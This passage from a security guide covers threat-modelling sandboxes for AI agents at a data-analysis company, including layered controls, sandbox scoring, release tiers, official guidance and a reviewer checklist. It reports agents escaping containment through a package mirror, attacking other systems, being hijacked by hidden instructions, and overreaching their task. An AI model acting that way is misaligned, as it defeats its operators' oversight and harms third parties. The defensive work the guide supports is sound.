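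The data-analysis company can run a short automatic suite after every infrastructure change to try the forbidden connections, the planted files and the extra tables. Fifty checks of five seconds each take about four minutes. The company can run the full $20,000 round after larger changes, such as a new kernel version or a newly connected service, and after the release of any much stronger model. A stronger model raises p even if the sandbox hasn't changed since the last round. The hardest containers in SandboxEscapeBench held for only about two months.

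After an intrusion, the company should also replay the attack against the repaired system. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists this among the October practices, along with checking that monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before any restart. A replay tests only the route the defenders already know. OpenAI's repair of 5 and 6 July might well have passed a replay, since the agents escaped through a different flaw on 8 July.

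### Two layers with one weakness

Suppose two controls each fail against 5% of attack campaigns. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of campaigns, or one in 400.

Now suppose that in 2% of campaigns the attacker finds one cause that defeats both. Each control still fails 5% of the time overall, so the other 98% of campaigns must account for the remaining three percentage points. Within those campaigns, each control fails 0.03 / 0.98 = 3.06% of the time. If these remaining failures are independent, the chance that both controls fail is

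0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² = 0.0209, or about 2.1%.

That is one campaign in 48, more than eight times the first figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A third control with the same weakness would lower it only to 2.0%. Reducing the shared cause from 2% to 0.2%, without changing how often each control fails, would lower it to about 0.4%.

A team that tests the controls one at a time will measure a 5% failure rate for each and may multiply these rates to estimate how often all the controls fail together. Measuring that joint rate directly would take dozens of full campaigns for each expected failure. It is quicker to work from the map by taking each component in turn, assuming the attacker controls it, and marking every control that stops working.

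| Shared cause | Controls that fail together | Recorded case |
|---|---|---|
| One kernel | File permissions, the system-call filter and the limit to one folder | Claude Cowork on the Mac, where one flaw in the guest kernel opened the user's files |
| One administrator account | The limits on every system that the account manages | The Hugging Face connector, whose credential worked on several clusters |
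| One proxy | The list of approved destinations and the protection of credentials | Docker's proxy, which an add-on could make send credentials elsewhere |

The data-analysis company's microVM and first firewall both depend on the host, so an attacker who escapes to the host gets past both. The second firewall is worth its cost because it runs in the cloud network under another administrator. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, a security vendor's guide, places network isolation outermost for the same reason, so that an agent has no general route to the internet even if every inner layer fails.

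A language model can also be a shared cause of failure. If one copy of a model writes code and another reviews it, text that misleads the first may also mislead the second. The October practices recommend that investigators have models from a different family cross-check the facts of an incident, and the same precaution makes sense for code review.

Each layer of defence needs its own alarm, because an intruder who gets past one layer unnoticed can take as long as necessary to attack the next. OpenAI argues that attackers facing several independent controls must get past all of them simultaneously, but that is true only if somebody notices the first failure.

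### What a sandbox score hides

Companies that buy a sandbox often want a grade for it. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, which appeared in March 2026, scores products on seven layers of defence. Each layer gets a strength from 0 to 4:

- 0 means no enforcement.
- 1 means that the code can simply ignore the control.
- 2 means that software outside the code's control enforces it.
- 3 means that the kernel enforces it and the code can't undo it.
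- 4 means that the thing to attack doesn't exist inside the sandbox.

A second number, from 0 to 3, records how finely the owner can adjust the control. The project mainly advises combining products and taking the highest score at each layer. One of its examples pairs E2B, a hosted service that runs code in Firecracker microVMs, with Warden, which adds controls on credentials and actions.

| Layer | E2B | Warden | Both |
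|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolation from the host | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2. Limits on memory, processor and disk | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3. Access to files | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4. Network access | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5. Credentials | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6. Control of destructive actions | None | 2 | 2 |
| 7. Records of what happened | 1 | 2 | 2 |

This is more informative than the word "sandboxed". For instance, E2B's score of 1 for credentials means that the code can read any secret its owner puts in the environment. georgebuilds calls the most common set-up, a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, "a false sense of security".

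The network row shows two limits of the method. Two controls of strength 2 get a combined score of 2 whether they are independent or rely on the same proxy, so the score doesn't reflect shared causes of failure. It also covers only the sandbox, not the services the sandbox may contact. An allowlist with one package mirror on it gets the same score whether or not the mirror has its own internet connection, and OpenAI's agents escaped through that connection.

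TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, praises the strength scale and identifies other gaps. Most of the scores come from documentation rather than hands-on testing. No layer covers what happens after containment fails, such as a kill switch or automatic replacement of credentials. The seventh layer covers the quality of the logs but not how fast an alarm reaches a person. The writer tried to score OpenAI's July environment from public disclosures and mostly couldn't, although the network control looked like a 2.

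Other grading schemes avoid some of these problems. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) grades in words, from "absent" to "strong", because a number would be more precise than the evidence supports. It reserves "strong" for claims backed by documented measurements, which for containment include a test of the boundary.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) ran 45 checks on five products and counted how many of seven Linux hardening features each applied by default. gVisor applied four, the container product Daytona one, and the microVM product microsandbox none. The paper does not rank products by this count because doing so would put a microVM below a container. gVisor's isolation is built from those features, whereas a microVM has its own kernel even without them.

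*SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, scores products by whether they have a documented feature for each of several common tasks. Its author concedes that a documented feature isn't necessarily easy to use.

A buyer can use the seven layers as a list of questions for the vendor, and ask which answers are based on tests. The taxonomy includes a program that checks a running sandbox, and its results are a better source than the taxonomy's published scores. The buyer still needs its own statements about what it built with the product, because a grade describes only the product.

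### Four possible releases

The company doesn't have to release everything it can build. Suppose that of the 20,000 daily runs, 12,000 need only the uploaded file and common packages, 7,500 need the warehouse or an extra package, and 500 need live information from the internet.

| | No code execution | Code without network | Code with the package server and warehouse | Code with open internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
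| Benefit | Summaries and simple questions | Calculations and charts from uploads | The same, with the customer's stored records | Live prices and any package |
| Daily runs served | Few | 12,000 | About 19,400 | 20,000 |
| Remaining routes | Hidden text, and any framework code that evaluates the model's text | A flaw in the microVM, and the report | The same, plus flaws in the warehouse and hostile packages | Every site on the internet |
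| Blast radius | One customer's answer, or the web application if it runs the text | One upload, or every run on the host after an escape | One upload and two tables, or the host's runs after an escape | Everything the run holds, and strangers' systems |
| Required controls | A search for hidden code evaluation, and limits on the model's tools | A fresh microVM per run, rebuilt reports, automatic suspension | The same, plus brokered access, package fingerprints and two firewalls | The same, plus a separate sandbox for browsing and limits on outgoing traffic |

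The third column allows for the 100 runs a day that fail because a package isn't on the approved list.

A release without code execution does not protect the company from a supplier who plants text to get a false summary. It is safer but not necessarily more accurate, because the model will make arithmetic mistakes that a program wouldn't. It removes the risk of remote code execution only if no framework evaluates the model's text as code, which Semantic Kernel did in the hotel finder.

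When the code has no network access, the supplier can still hide the uploaded data in a report that the sales manager then forwards. A hostile customer with a zero-day in the microVM software also remains a threat. Adding the package server and the warehouse lets the supplier take the two tables the same way. It also introduces an attacker the controls don't stop, the maintainer of a trusted package, whose malicious release gets through the importer's scan. That release can still send data out only through the report.

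Open internet access leaves the platform exposed to almost every adversary. Hidden instructions can make an agent send the customer's data out within seconds. A hostile customer can attack other companies from the platform's addresses, as OpenAI's agents did from the machine at Modal. A model that goes too far in pursuing its task can do the same without any attacker.

The company should choose a release for each run before the model reads the file. On the assumed figures, 60% of runs would then have no access to the warehouse, including about 44 of the 73 runs a year that the company expects hidden instructions to hijack. The 500 runs that need live information can use the two-sandbox method. Giving every run open internet access would serve about 3% more runs than the package server and warehouse do, but would expose the data in all 73 hijacked runs.

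The six agencies recommend phased deployment, with access and autonomy increasing at each stage. The data-analysis company could begin with 1% of its customers, which limits the damage from a mistake. But a trial with no hijackings is weak evidence of security. Hidden instructions hijack an estimated one run in 100,000, so at 200 runs a day the company would expect to wait about 500 days for the first. The trial will reveal broken analyses and false alarms, but the red team has to supply the attacks.

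### What governments advise

Official guidance for agents is recent and voluntary. Executive Gov reported that in 2025 NIST published a concept paper on adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*, NIST's AI centre learned from early tests of agent hijacking that evaluations have to anticipate unknown weaknesses.

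The Australian Signals Directorate, CISA, the NSA, the UK's NCSC, and the Canadian and New Zealand cyber security centres published joint guidance on 1 May 2026. They tell organisations to build threat models with OWASP's lists and ATLAS, to test regularly whether agents can get past safeguards, and to prevent agents from writing to logs. They also say that the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. The NCSC's shorter advice, carried by the trade site New Business, is to start small and plan for failure.

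The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that rules out the data-analysis company's product, since its customers upload business records. The company can't meet this advice by adding controls, but it can limit the first release to uploaded files, tell customers which kinds of data to keep out, and record that the release goes beyond the uses the agencies recommend.

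Officials mostly present agent security as an extension of existing practice. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement among people who wrote to NIST that established security principles still apply but need adapting. In August, NIST similarly said that many of the identity problems agents bring are decades old.

The October practices make stronger assumptions than the May guidance about what agents will do. They say operators should build controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) They also say leaders should start or resume a test, training run or deployment only if they are satisfied with the risk. National Law Review, a legal publication, expects the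 practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably.

The practices cover incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. Under this definition, a prompt injection counts as an instruction, so incidents caused by one are excluded. The Mitiga co-founder criticises this exclusion, and also objects that the recommended monitoring covers the model, its software, the host and the network but not identities and access tokens. Both criticisms matter to the data-analysis company because its most likely incident is a hijacked run misusing its access to the warehouse. The company should adopt the practices on testing, shutdown and recovery, but apply them to prompt injection as well.

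NIST filled part of the second gap on 27 October with ten tenets for agent identity. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own traceable identity, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. An agent's permissions should also be separate from its decisions about what to try, because "guardrails alone are insufficient". NIST says current standards don't yet fully meet every tenet. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents is still to come.

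### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer who didn't build the system should be able to answer these questions from the threat model and the test reports.

1. Which services can running code contact, and what can each of those contact in turn?
2. Which kernel does the code run on, and what else shares it?
3. What does a run hold, and what could it do with that without any exploit?
4. How much skill, time and money does the attacker have, and when did the team last revise those figures?
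5. What result would disprove each control's statement?
6. Which single component would defeat the most controls if an attacker took it over?
7. Who attacked which version, from which starting positions and with what budget? Did they find the planted fault?
8. Which programs open the files that a run produces?
9. How long did it take to stop every run in the last drill?
10. What does the team trust without checking, and who accepted that risk?
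11. Which adversary does this release leave unanswered, and have customers been told?

A reviewer can spot some signs of a poor threat model before reaching the end of the list. The map has one box labelled "internal services". The isolation section names a product but doesn't explain how it isolates code. The evidence for a control is a vendor's score, a clean vulnerability scan or a year without incidents. Every test passed, and nobody can describe a test that would have failed. The assumed attacker is capable enough to justify the controls the company already bought, but never capable enough to require another. If the company gave up no feature, connection or permission because of the threat model, the team probably wrote it after making the decisions.
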